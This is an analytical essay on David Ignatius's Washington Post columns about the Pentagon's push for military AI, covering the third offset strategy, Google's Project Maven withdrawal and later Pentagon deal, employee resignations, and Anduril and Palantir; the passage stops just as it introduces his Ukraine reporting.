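# David Ignatius on Silicon Valley, the Pentagon and military AI

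## Why Ignatius thought the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley, 2016 to mid-2018

David Ignatius writes a column on foreign affairs and national security for The Washington Post. Since 2016 he has argued there that the United States will lose its military edge over China unless the Pentagon can draw on the artificial intelligence (AI) talent of commercial technology companies. He relies on interviews with senior officials and on closed gatherings, including those of the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan circle of current and former national-security officials that meets each summer in Colorado and admits a few journalists. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison describes its discussions as strictly off the record (Allison (2024), in *The National Insecurity of AI*), and Ignatius's reports from Aspen name some speakers and leave others anonymous. He also takes part in the discussions,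 and the launch announcement for *Technology and National Security*, the group's book on its 2018 meeting, lists him among the experts. Working this way gives him early access to the people who make policy, but it also means that the officials who explain a programme to him are often the ones who want money for it.

### The third offset strategy

By 2014 American defence planners believed that China and Russia had used the years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan to build long-range air defences and strike weapons, which would make it much harder for the United States to bring forces to a fight in Asia or Europe. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) traces the Pentagon's response, the third offset strategy. An "offset" is a technical advantage that makes up for an enemy's strength elsewhere. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons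 to counter the Soviet bloc's larger forces, and from the 1970s it relied on stealth and precision-guided weapons. The third offset was meant to come from AI, robotics and autonomous weapons. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, was the plan's chief advocate and became Ignatius's main source on it.

In February 2016 Work and General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to Ignatius for a column that HeraldNet carried as *U.S. military looks to go high-tech to deter Russia, China*. They described robot weapons, teams of humans and machines, and soldiers with enhanced powers. Much of the research had been secret until a few months before. Work showed him a Perdix, a drone less than a foot long. A large plane had launched it with 25 others the previous summer, and they had flown together in a tight grid. Ignatius also reported that for 2017 the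 Pentagon wanted $3 billion for advanced weapons to counter threats such as a long-range Chinese attack on American ships, $3 billion for undersea systems, $3 billion for human-machine teams and drone swarms, $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic systems that use AI, and $500 million for war games and other tests. The total, $11.2 billion, was under 2 percent of the Pentagon's budget for the year.

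The case for these weapons was deterrence. Work told Ignatius that he wanted to "inject enough uncertainty in the minds of the Russians and the Chinese" for them to doubt that they could win a war without nuclear weapons. He gave a fuller account in December 2016, in an interview for the column that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted as *The 'Third Offset Strategy'*. Computers would link sensors, weapons and logistics into networks too fast and widespread for an enemy to keep up with. Such a network would overwhelm the enemy's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which strategists call the OODA loop. A commander who cannot work out what the defender will see, or what will hit back, cannot plan an attack with confidence and has less reason to launch one.

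Ignatius had added the nuclear side of the argument in August, after Work spoke to the Aspen Strategy Group. In *America Is No Longer Guaranteed Military Victory. These Weapons Could Change That* (2016), a column that also ran in Asharq Al-Awsat, Ignatius wrote that Pentagon planners could no longer guarantee a president that the United States would prevail in the early days of a conventional war. He added that advocates of the plan thought stronger conventional forces might be the only way to keep such a war from turning nuclear. His examples of possible weapons came from a 2014 study by Robert Martinage of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. They included unmanned submarines, seabed pods that would hide drones until a war began, electromagnetic rail guns, and lasers that could blind enemy sensors. Work used milder language than the column's headline,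 saying in December that the American edge had been eroding for some time but that the erosion was not yet at a critical stage.

Paul Rosenzweig, a former Department of Homeland Security official, replied to the February column on the security-law site Lawfare the day the Post printed it. He supported using America's technological advantage and hoped the country could maintain it. The worry is that weapons that run on software and networks make the military more dependent on computer systems that an enemy can attack. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, treats this as a paradox, because the digital links that make American forces so capable also make them vulnerable. *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, in The National Interest, adds that an enemy who knows American forces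 depend on their networks has a reason to strike those networks first, which makes a crisis more dangerous. Ignatius had raised this possibility at the end of his December column, where he asked whether the new weapons would make relations with Russia and China more or less stable, but he did not answer the question.

In his February and December columns, Ignatius wrote little about who would build the technology. He described it as an American advantage, as if the Pentagon already had it. Gentile and colleagues explain that the Pentagon could drive innovation itself during the two earlier offsets, but by 2014 most innovation came from commercial firms, especially in Silicon Valley, that had little interest in selling to the military. Work's plan depended on those firms. Gentile and colleagues also question the history behind the plan, since no Soviet invasion ever tested the earlier offsets.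 They think it is too early to tell whether the third offset has countered Chinese and Russian gains, though they credit it with shaping the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

### The Aspen column of August 2018

Russia was at least as prominent as China in Ignatius's 2016 columns. By August 2018, when the Aspen Strategy Group met for three days on technology and national security, China had become the main rival, and Ignatius opened his argument with it. According to *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers*, the meeting's "big takeaway" was that the future of warfare had arrived and China was poised to dominate it.

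Ignatius began with legacy systems, the expensive crewed weapons of older design such as aircraft carriers, bombers and fighter jets. The Pentagon plans its shipbuilding 30 years ahead, so it might still be launching carriers in 2048, although he thought they were already highly vulnerable. For support he cited Christian Brose, then staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who had written a paper for the meeting. Brose complained that the United States had a few exquisite, expensive machines that it could not easily replace and that President Eisenhower would have recognised. Ignatius did not cite any war game or Chinese missile as evidence that carriers were vulnerable.

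Brose wanted large numbers of cheap, unmanned, autonomous systems in their place. He explained his reasoning at more length in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a Foreign Affairs essay he adapted from the paper, which Majalla reprinted. He argued that cheap sensors, especially on small satellites, will soon leave big ships and aircraft unable to hide. Dozens of autonomous vessels could replace one destroyer, and an enemy would have to find and hit them all. If destroying a system takes the enemy more time and money than replacing it takes the United States, the United States wins over time. Uncrewed systems also save money because they don't have to keep a crew alive. Ignatius left out Brose's concession that autonomous systems might rely on carriers and other legacy systems for some years.

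Ignatius explained why the change had not come by quoting Senator John McCain, Brose's boss, who blamed a "military-industrial-congressional complex". In his essay, Brose was more specific about the interests involved: officials whose power comes from knowing the present system, pilots and ship drivers who do not want to lose their jobs to machines, companies that earn billions from traditional weapons, and members of Congress who will hear from unhappy constituents. He thought these people were more likely to defeat reform than ethical protests like the one that had led Google that year to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video.

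### The money

One number in the column is wrong. Ignatius reported Brose's calculation that only .006 percent of the $74 billion in new defence spending the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2019 was for science and technology. Taken literally, that is $74 billion × 0.00006, or about $4.4 million.

The published figure does not match those in the Department of Defense's *Overview* (2018) of that budget. The Pentagon asked for $686.1 billion, $74.2 billion more than it was then receiving under a stopgap funding law. For science and technology it asked for $13.7 billion, up from $13.2 billion in its request of the year before. The more exact sums in a budget table, *Department of Defense Spending Chart*, show a rise of $462 million. That is 0.0062 of the $74.2 billion increase, or 0.62 percent. The published figure is too small by a factor of a hundred, almost certainly because somebody read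 the fraction as a percentage. Brose's essay in Foreign Affairs does not include the number, so the slip could be his or Ignatius's.

Even the corrected figure, well under one percent of the increase, supports the complaint, but it is a poor measure because it compares a rise over the previous year's request with a rise over the stopgap law. Congress eventually gave science and technology $14.9 billion for 2018, and the Pentagon was asking for 8 percent less than that. In a defence budget, however, "science and technology" covers only the early stages of research. In *FY19 Budget Request*, Will Thomas (2018) of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported large increases for late-stage development, prototypes and testing. The budget of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which was working on swarming drones in 2016, was to grow from about $850 million to more than $1.4 billion. So the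 Pentagon did want to spend more on new weapons, and the shortage was in the early research that would lead to later ones.

Congress was also more willing than Ignatius implied, at least to pay for research. In May 2018 Brose's own committee, the Senate Armed Services Committee, voted to add about $1.2 billion for research and development, most of it for science and technology, according to the trade news site Breaking Defense's *SASC Doubles Down On R&D Budget, Pushing New Tech The Pentagon Missed* (2018). It approved two fewer F-35 fighters than the Air Force wanted and authorised $150 million to build ties between the Pentagon, universities and the commercial technology industry. All four congressional panels in a later edition of the *Department of Defense Spending Chart* proposed more for science and technology than the Pentagon had requested, with proposals ranging from $13.8 billion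 to $15.4 billion. AIP reported that Senate appropriators wanted an extra $308 million for AI. However, research spending doesn't threaten constituents' jobs. Brose's prediction was about what Congress would do once new weapons began to displace old ones, and the 2018 budget votes hardly tested that.

Where the column deals directly with Silicon Valley, it discusses the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a small office that Ash Carter, President Obama's last defence secretary, set up in 2015 to buy technology quickly from commercial companies. It had branches in Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin. Ignatius wrote that it thrived at first and negotiated 60 contracts with start-ups. Under President Trump it slowed down. Christopher Kirchhoff, a former DIUx partner, blamed a lack of funds and bureaucratic support, even though Defence Secretary Jim Mattis favoured the office. The budget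 partly supports Kirchhoff's explanation. Thomas noted that the administration was again seeking about $29 million in development money for DIUx and that House appropriators had been slow to support it, but also that the Pentagon planned to raise its operating money from $24 million to over $40 million. Even with that increase, the two sums together came to roughly one ten-thousandth of the Pentagon's request, which was very little for an office meant to connect the military with the technology industry.

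### Danzig's warning

Ignatius did not think faster adoption was enough. He called a paper by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, "brilliant" and repeated its warning that AI weapons would bring new risks of losing control.

Danzig had made the argument that May in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security. Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks but does not prevent accidents. Rivals soon acquire whatever the United States invents, and many of them will spend less on safety, so American progress adds to the number of complex systems that can fail or interact in unforeseen ways. Danzig also expected little from the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who must approve what the machine proposes. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) illustrates how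 this safeguard can fail. A person may decide whether to retaliate while a faulty system points at the wrong target. If a coding error has mixed live rounds with training ammunition, the person learns of it only after giving the order to fire. The article also describes a real case, Air France 447, which crashed, killing all 228 people on board, after a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot and unexpectedly returned the plane to manual control.

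Ignatius took Danzig's advice about design, which was to think hard beforehand, plan for failure, and avoid a "Dr. Strangelove" world of unsafe killer robots. He left out Danzig's more demanding proposal that the United States work with its opponents on shared controls, reporting systems and treaties. He also left out Danzig's expectation that the pursuit of superiority would itself raise the risk of losing control. Both points are hard to reconcile with the column's main message that America must hurry. Ignatius endorsed Danzig's advice and the need for speed without weighing one against the other, and he did not answer the question about stability he had raised in December 2016.

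### China's lead

Ignatius's case for urgency assumes that AI will decide future wars and that China is poised to lead in it. As evidence of AI's power, he pointed to systems that had taught themselves to beat people at chess and Go and that recognised voices and objects better than people do. He wrote that they would soon be driving weapons. He offered one concrete fact as evidence of China's lead, which was that Chinese companies had won an object-detection competition two years running.

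Detecting objects has an obvious military use, as Project Maven shows. But a contest between companies is weak evidence about armies, and Ignatius did not name a Chinese weapon that used such software or compare the two countries' spending, researchers or computing power. The rest of his evidence was the judgement of people he had listened to. His 2016 columns had offered somewhat more, including a RAND study which warned that a war with China could bring inconclusive fighting and steep losses on both sides, and Work's mention of a Pentagon chart of the declining American edge. Both concerned conventional military strength, where China could gain a great deal without leading in AI. Gentile and colleagues present the Chinese and Russian gains as American defence planners perceived them, and do not examine how far US intelligence assessments agreed.

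## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and the effort to win back engineers, 2018 to 2019

In June 2018, two months before the Aspen meeting, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff at a Friday meeting that the company would not renew its contract for Project Maven. The Pentagon was losing its best-known partner in Silicon Valley. This hurt an argument that rested on commercial AI talent more than DIUx's small budget did, because Google had that talent and thousands of its employees did not want the Pentagon to use it. Ignatius wrote about their refusal in two columns over the following months, and the second was much more sympathetic to the engineers than the first.

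### What Maven asked of Google

The military's drones record far more video than people can watch. For one sensor system, Gorgon Stare, 21 analysts worked full-time to review just 15 percent of the footage, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 to automate some of this work. It asked bidders for machine-learning tools that would help analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones, The Intercept reported, so that American forces could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September and tried to conceal it behind another contractor, ECS Federal of Virginia.

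The programme is partly classified, but people familiar with it described the software to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. The algorithms tagged types of object in the video, which helped analysts focus on potential targets. The algorithms did not select the targets or order strikes.

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's role in Project Maven in March 2018. By early April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy that it would never build warfare technology, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). Just Security's *Google Employees’ Ire Over DoD’s AI Work* quotes their more specific worry that Google's analysis of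 wide-area video would serve "military surveillance" and could lead to "potential lethal outcomes". This objection applies to anyone who supplies a step in a process that can end in a killing, even if the software does not choose the target itself.

By May more than 4,000 employees had signed the letter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*. Nearly a dozen employees resigned, and over 700 academics sent their own letter. The signatories made up only about 6 percent of Google's 70,000 staff, but Ignatius later explained that Pichai was swayed mainly by opposition from some of the top engineers on whom Google's future depended.

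Google let the contract run until March 2019 and did not rule out other military AI work. Within a week of Greene's announcement, it published a set of AI principles. It pledged not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help injure them. Whether Maven would have broken that pledge is arguable, since software that tags trucks in a video does not directly injure anyone.

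### The column of November 2018

Ignatius wrote the first column from a conference that SparkCognition, an AI company, sponsored on the day of the midterm elections. It ran in The Day as *China's lead on AI catching U.S. unprepared* and listed the engineers among several American weaknesses. Congress had called for a national AI commission that did not yet exist. The Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had $1.75 billion to spend over six years, which critics thought far too little. Ash Carter, the former defence secretary, suggested an "AI Czar", because no agency had the power to coordinate the effort. China could direct money and people as it liked.

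The US government has to persuade people to work with it, and Ignatius called it an "awkward problem" that employees of the best AI companies seemed reluctant to do so. He traced their reluctance to Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. He wrote that when Google agreed to help develop "battlefield algorithms", so many employees signed petitions that the company had to back out. Microsoft, by contrast, had "bravely" announced that it would sell advanced technology to military and intelligence agencies. By using the word "bravely", Ignatius treated staff objections as pressure for a company to withstand. He did not quote any protesters or explain what the Google letter had objected to.

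Ignatius relayed a proposal from Robert Work, his main source on the third offset, for an AI "training corps" modeled on the National Guard. The Pentagon would pay for members' advanced technical education. In return, they would train on government systems for two days a month and join major exercises for two weeks a year. They would keep their jobs at Google or Microsoft, but the government could call them up in an emergency. The corps might well help with a shortage of skills inside the government, but it would do little to resolve the dispute over Maven. Engineers who think their employer should stay out of war are unlikely to volunteer for it.

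### The column of January 2019

The Washington Post published the second column on 24 January 2019 as *Can the Pentagon build a bridge to the tech community?*, and HeraldNet reprinted it as *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*. In it, Ignatius blamed secrecy for what had gone wrong. He wrote that Google's executives had wanted a larger share of national-security business, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated, but kept the project from their employees. A "tight-lipped Pentagon" then made matters worse. Google's staff felt misled, and officials were furious at losing a project they saw as a way to detect terrorists. The use of ECS Federal as cover supports his account of Google's secrecy.

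Ignatius now wrote that the engineers "aren't wrong" to demand rules for this kind of warfare. He backed the AI Principles Project, which the Defense Innovation Board had launched the previous October to draw up ethical rules through public debate. The project held its first major public meeting at Harvard that week. Pentagon officials and about a dozen AI experts, some of them strong critics of American military actions, discussed privacy, how to hold people accountable for what an AI system does, and whether to accept a powerful algorithm whose results cannot be explained. Meetings at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were to follow. Ignatius thought the dialogue could still collapse, with "dire consequences" for American military strength.

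Ignatius made clear that the project was also a recruitment campaign. The Center for Public Integrity obtained an internal memo, sent to roughly 50 defence officials in June 2018, which warned that the Pentagon could not compete without winning the "hearts and minds" of key supporters. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the principles review, called the engineers' concerns legitimate and said they needed a "meaningful, verifiable commitment". Yet he did not expect the board to change the existing policy on autonomous weapons. That policy, from 2012, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without defining the phrase, and officials told the Center that it confused people inside the Pentagon. Ignatius did not mention the policy, or that the protest had already had some effect. The Trump administration had been discussing how to make clearer to military engineers that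 the policy permits autonomous weapons, and the Maven dispute halted that discussion, at least for a time.

In the column's most telling passage, a Pentagon official tried to assure one of Google's leading AI engineers that the Constitution and the Bill of Rights would prevent American excesses. The engineer replied that they meant little to him because he was not a US citizen. Ignatius did not comment on the reply, but the engineer had a point legally as well as emotionally. Constitutional protections largely do not extend to foreigners abroad, whom Maven's drones were filming. An appeal to American values could not settle the matter for him, but a binding rule on how the military may use AI on anyone, regardless of nationality, perhaps could.

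### Three descriptions of one programme

Ignatius described Maven differently each time he wrote about it. In November 2018 he referred to "battlefield algorithms". Two months later he described algorithms for "nonlethal monitoring" of surveillance video to detect threatening movement, and in December 2022 he wrote of "targeting algorithms".

None of these descriptions is simply false. Tagging an object in a video doesn't itself kill anyone, but it helps someone choose what to bomb. How reasonable the employees look depends on which description is used. If Maven was only for monitoring, they had misunderstood it, and more openness from Google and the Pentagon might have prevented the revolt, which is roughly what Ignatius argued in January 2019. If it was part of targeting, they had understood it well enough, and more openness would not have removed their objection.

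The evidence favours the second reading. The Pentagon had told bidders that it wanted to target air strikes better, and Work, who opposed the protest, conceded that Maven "might end up with us taking a shot". Some employees did fear uses that the software could not perform. A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that colleagues heard the word "drones" and soon thought of automatic target recognition and targeted killing. By 2022 other companies had developed Maven into a targeting system, so Ignatius's last description may partly reflect the later programme.

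Ignatius's figure for the contract needs a similar correction. He called it "relatively small", at $9 million, the sum Google's executives had used when they played the project down. The Intercept reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, about forty times the $6 million a year that $9 million over 18 months represents. The whole of Maven cost the Pentagon only about $70 million in 2017, so Google must have been counting on a far larger programme. Ignatius did report that executives wanted more government business, but not how much, which mattered more to employees deciding whether to object than the size of the initial contract.

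### Critics of Google, and the industry's military contracts

Work criticised Google much more harshly in public than Ignatius did. Breaking Defense reported that he called the withdrawal dangerous and naïve, and said the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard to themselves". He thought Maven was the least objectionable thing the Pentagon could have asked for, and said it might save 500 people from an attack. He also accused Google of helping China by opening an AI centre in Beijing, and said the Chinese military would use anything that went on there. He based this on China's policy of "civil-military fusion", under which the army has ties to every major company and university, but he did not point to any technology that had passed from Google to the army. Ignatius left this charge out of both columns and mentioned only that Google's plan for a search engine in China, since shelved,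 had deepened the Pentagon's anger.

A former defence official who replied to the protesters in Just Security was gentler, admiring their letter but arguing that AI could reduce human error and therefore civilian deaths. The official also argued that employees who disliked the wars would do better to challenge the powers that presidents had held since the attacks of September 2001. This is a serious answer to the worry about lethal outcomes, though engineers who accepted it would be helping with the strikes while they waited for Congress to reconsider the wars.

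Many technology companies, meanwhile, were selling to the military on a large scale. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the anthropologist Roberto González for Brown University's Costs of War project, describes a military-industrial complex expanding from the Washington area to Silicon Valley. González found that the five largest military contracts to major technology firms between 2018 and 2022 had ceilings totaling at least $53 billion, as Common Dreams reported. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, so the amount actually paid could be much lower. Even so, these firms were willing to work with the military during a period that began in the year of the Google revolt.

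González's total is evidence about companies, but Ignatius's complaint in 2018 was about their employees. Executives may sell the Pentagon cloud computing worth billions while the few people who can build the best vision software refuse to work on drones. Ethics may not have been the main obstacle either. According to Breaking Defense, most companies stayed away because of bureaucracy, since they thought the Pentagon was too small and unprofitable a customer to justify the effort of complying with its regulations. Eric Gillespie, the founder of the data company Govini, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the Defense Department. If bureaucracy kept the other 98 away, better ethics rules would have brought in few of them.

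### The rules, and Google's return

The Defense Innovation Board published its proposed principles for military AI on 31 October 2019, after 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). The principles cover combat and non-combat uses but ban no type of weapon. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* lists the principles as responsible, equitable, reliable, traceable and governable. This means people should answer for what a system does, guard against unintended bias, test it for its intended use, be able to examine how it works, and be able to switch it off. The proposals were not legally binding (Gregg, 2019, *Pentagon advisory board releases principles for ethical use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020.

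Ignatius had hoped that public rules would persuade engineers to help. Instead, Google's management brought the company back by loosening its own rules. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its public principles. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that on 27 April 2026 Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". A few days later the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google has kept some limits. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

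The contract also states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts quoted in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. The surveillance clause covers only domestic surveillance, so, like the Constitution, it would not reassure the engineer who was not a US citizen.

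More than 560 employees had asked Pichai to refuse such a deal, in an open letter published hours before news of it broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter later gathered about a thousand names, and Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Beatrice Nolan heard several explanations for why the outcome differed from 2018, none of which suggests that the Pentagon's principles had persuaded anyone. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff could organise on. Google was also no longer alone, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms and only Anthropic had refused.

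Some of the people whose skills Ignatius wanted for the military resigned instead. A Google director left in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, had drafted a framework of limits for government contracts and lobbied senior colleagues for it. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, recounts that the framework was not evaluated. In October, Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned from DeepMind. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that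 she objected to the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

The first half of Ignatius's premise, that the talent is in commercial firms, seems right for the most advanced AI, since the Pentagon now gets its general-purpose models from those firms. It was less true of Maven. The Center for Public Integrity reported that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's work. Chris Lynch, who recruited technical experts for the Pentagon, warned that lesser engineers would build "a far less capable product", but the programme grew after Google left.

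There is much less evidence for the second half of the idea, that public rules can win over the engineers. The Pentagon did not offer the enforceable limits that the protesters of 2026 wanted, so nobody has really tried the strongest version. It is also unclear how much the Pentagon needs the objectors' consent. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could replace those who leave, but organisers at DeepMind's London office told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that the company's researchers are scarce and hard to replace.

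On 12 November 2026 two unions asked a British arbitration body to trigger a ballot on union recognition at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Staff want a contractual right to refuse work on ethical grounds, particularly on technology that lets militaries automate killing. Steinhorn reported that DeepMind says a union could bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts its members work on.

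## Anduril, Palantir and the case for new weapons makers, 2020 to 2022

Google's engineers had doubts about military work, but Anduril and Palantir wanted it. From 2020 to 2022, Ignatius drew much of his evidence from people at these two firms. Anduril makes sensors and autonomous weapons, and Palantir makes software that combines data for armies and intelligence agencies.

### Lost war games and cheap robots

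The Washington Post's *Think we have military primacy over China?* (2020) is Ignatius's review of *The Kill Chain*, a book by Christian Brose, the former Senate staff director whose Aspen paper had shaped Ignatius's August 2018 column. A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to deciding, striking and checking the result. Brose argued that the United States had neglected its kill chain while improving its older systems, and that the chain would fail almost at once in a war with China. He expected China to disable American spy and communications satellites and hit the bases in Guam and Japan with precision missiles. Aircraft carriers would have to sail out of range, and China would shoot down the tankers that F-35 fighters need to refuel on the way to their targets.

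Ignatius now supported his earlier warning about carriers by naming the DF-21, a Chinese anti-ship ballistic missile. He also quoted Brose's claim that the United States had lost its war games against China "almost every single time" over the past decade. He had a better example of congressional resistance, too. Congress refused when the Pentagon tried to retire a carrier in 2019, which fits Brose's earlier prediction.

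Brose wanted the United States to stop trying to project power and instead deny China military dominance, using many cheap autonomous weapons. Ignatius wrote that the Valkyrie, an unmanned aircraft, was nearly as capable as a fighter and cost about 45 times less than an F-35. He wrote that the Orca, an unmanned submarine, cost 300 times less than a $3.2 billion Virginia-class attack submarine, which works out at about $10.7 million. He said such systems already existed, but Boeing had not yet delivered an Orca to the Navy, so its price was a forecast. A low price also matters little unless the cheap machine can do enough of the expensive one's work, and Ignatius compared capabilities only for the Valkyrie. He added that these robots had no lobby to rival the giant defence contractors, but that can't explain much about the Orca, because Boeing is one of those contractors.

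Nobody outside the government can check Brose's war-game record, because the Pentagon keeps the results secret. The Washington Times (2023) reported that analysts and organisers have said China often wins, which is a weaker claim than Brose's. Cancian and Heginbotham's *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023, offers the best public comparison. It describes a game about a Chinese landing on Taiwan that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 24 times. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. According to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Why we believe the US still has the upper hand*, the result depends on American forces intervening directly, Japan letting them fight from its bases, and Taiwan's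 army resisting stubbornly.

A reader of the column would have expected the United States to lose over Taiwan, and the CSIS games make that look doubtful. They do not directly contradict the column, which did not explain what counted as losing or what the secret games assumed. Planners who design a game to expose weaknesses may also see more defeats than a neutral forecaster would. The CSIS games support Brose better on losses, because a country that may lose hundreds of aircraft while winning has good reason to want aircraft it can replace.

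### Brose's employer

The column identified Brose, who was urging the Pentagon to buy cheap autonomous weapons, as a former Senate staff director and close adviser to John McCain. It did not mention that he worked for Anduril, which sold such weapons. Ignatius could easily have told his readers this, because Brose's job was public. Defense News' *McCain's staff director to lead strategy for Silicon Valley tech firm Anduril* (2018) announced his appointment in November 2018 and noted that he was already writing a book. U.S. Congress' *Witness Biographies* (2020), from a hearing three months before the column, lists him as Anduril's head of strategy. The author page of his publisher, Hachette Book Group, gives his later title at the company, chief strategy officer.

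The omission does not make the argument wrong. Brose had made the same argument to the Aspen Strategy Group before he joined Anduril, and neither the Valkyrie nor the Orca is one of its products. The omission matters more for claims that readers had to take on Brose's word, mainly those about the war-game record.

Anduril was then three years old. Its founders included Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, and Trae Stephens, a partner at Peter Thiel's venture-capital firm Founders Fund. Thiel had also co-founded Palantir, where Stephens had worked, as had Anduril's chief executive and chief operating officer. Anduril's main product was Lattice, software that combines data from many sensors into one picture of an area. Luckey and Stephens had argued in The Washington Post in August 2018 that companies which shun the Pentagon help America's adversaries.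 Brose was gentler, telling Defense News that Google was not typical and that many engineers would come to work on hard problems.

Ignatius seems not to have written a column specifically about Anduril or Luckey in these years. The closest is *In Warfare, the Future is Now* (2021), which describes demonstrations by two start-ups. At an empty warehouse in Virginia, a small drone from Shield AI flew in through a window, mapped the rooms and came out. Its software ran on board, so an enemy could not stop it by jamming a link to headquarters. In a Washington office, Brose handed Ignatius virtual-reality goggles that showed a live feed from Anduril's test range in California. Ignatius picked out a suspicious object and asked Lattice where it had been half an hour earlier and where it was likely to go next. Brose said one person could now operate many systems, instead of many people operating one.

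This time Ignatius named Brose's job and approved of the move, writing that Brose was "walking the talk". He also disclosed that his wife, a software engineer at BAE Systems, had worked on a military research project he described. The column is more careful about risk than the review was. Ignatius warned that cheap autonomous weapons make conflict more likely by making attacks easier and less bloody, which partly answered the question about stability he had left open in 2016. He still relied only on the companies' own demonstrations, in places and conditions they had chosen.

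Anduril had about 700 employees and was valued at $4.6 billion, according to an article reposted on the website of the software firm C3 AI (2021). General Dynamics, an established contractor, had 84,000 employees in the United States alone.

### Eric Schmidt's warning

In *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?* (September 2022), Ignatius discussed a report from a group led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The report warned that the United States was unlikely to close its technology gaps with China without "targeted action". Ignatius listed the consequences it predicted, including Chinese control of the next economy, the loss of the American military edge and the annexation of Taiwan. The report called for an industrial policy for technology that went beyond the new semiconductor subsidies, and said that no person or process in the government was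 responsible for keeping the country ahead. Ash Carter had made much the same complaint in 2018.

Ignatius disclosed that Schmidt had paid for the report. He also described critics' charge that the investments it proposed would subsidise profitable companies such as Google, and that Schmidt and his colleagues were therefore advancing their industry's interests. The report's answer was that the investments would benefit all Americans. That does not really answer the critics, because a policy can benefit both the country and its advocates. The harder task is to work out how much of the money would fund things companies would have paid for anyway. Schmidt's interests also grew. Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, named him among the investors who had put more than $10 million into D3, a programme for military start-ups in Kyiv.

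Schmidt was also a familiar source for Ignatius. Washington Post Live's *Transcript* of an event on the military's digital transformation shows Ignatius hosting Schmidt, Brandon Tseng of Shield AI and Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official. Ignatius told the audience that Flournoy's consultancy helped small technology companies through Pentagon procurement.

Ignatius was surprisingly less alarmed in the September column than in 2018, when he had reported that China was poised to dominate future war. He now pointed out that China's growth was slowing, its population trends were poor and clumsy government intervention had shaken its technology sector. He wrote that such frightening scenarios "might overstate the extent of China's advantage" and that it was hard to say whether America was losing. He valued the report as a reminder of the consequences of being wrong. This argument for taking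 precautions is easier to defend than a forecast of defeat, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on them.

### How Palantir's software worked in Ukraine

Three months later Ignatius reported on the war in Ukraine, visiting Kyiv and a British training camp for Ukrainian recruits. He wrote two long columns on what Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called algorithmic warfare, the use of software and AI to combine sensor data, find targets and match weapons to them. The first, *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, is his most detailed technical reporting on the subject.

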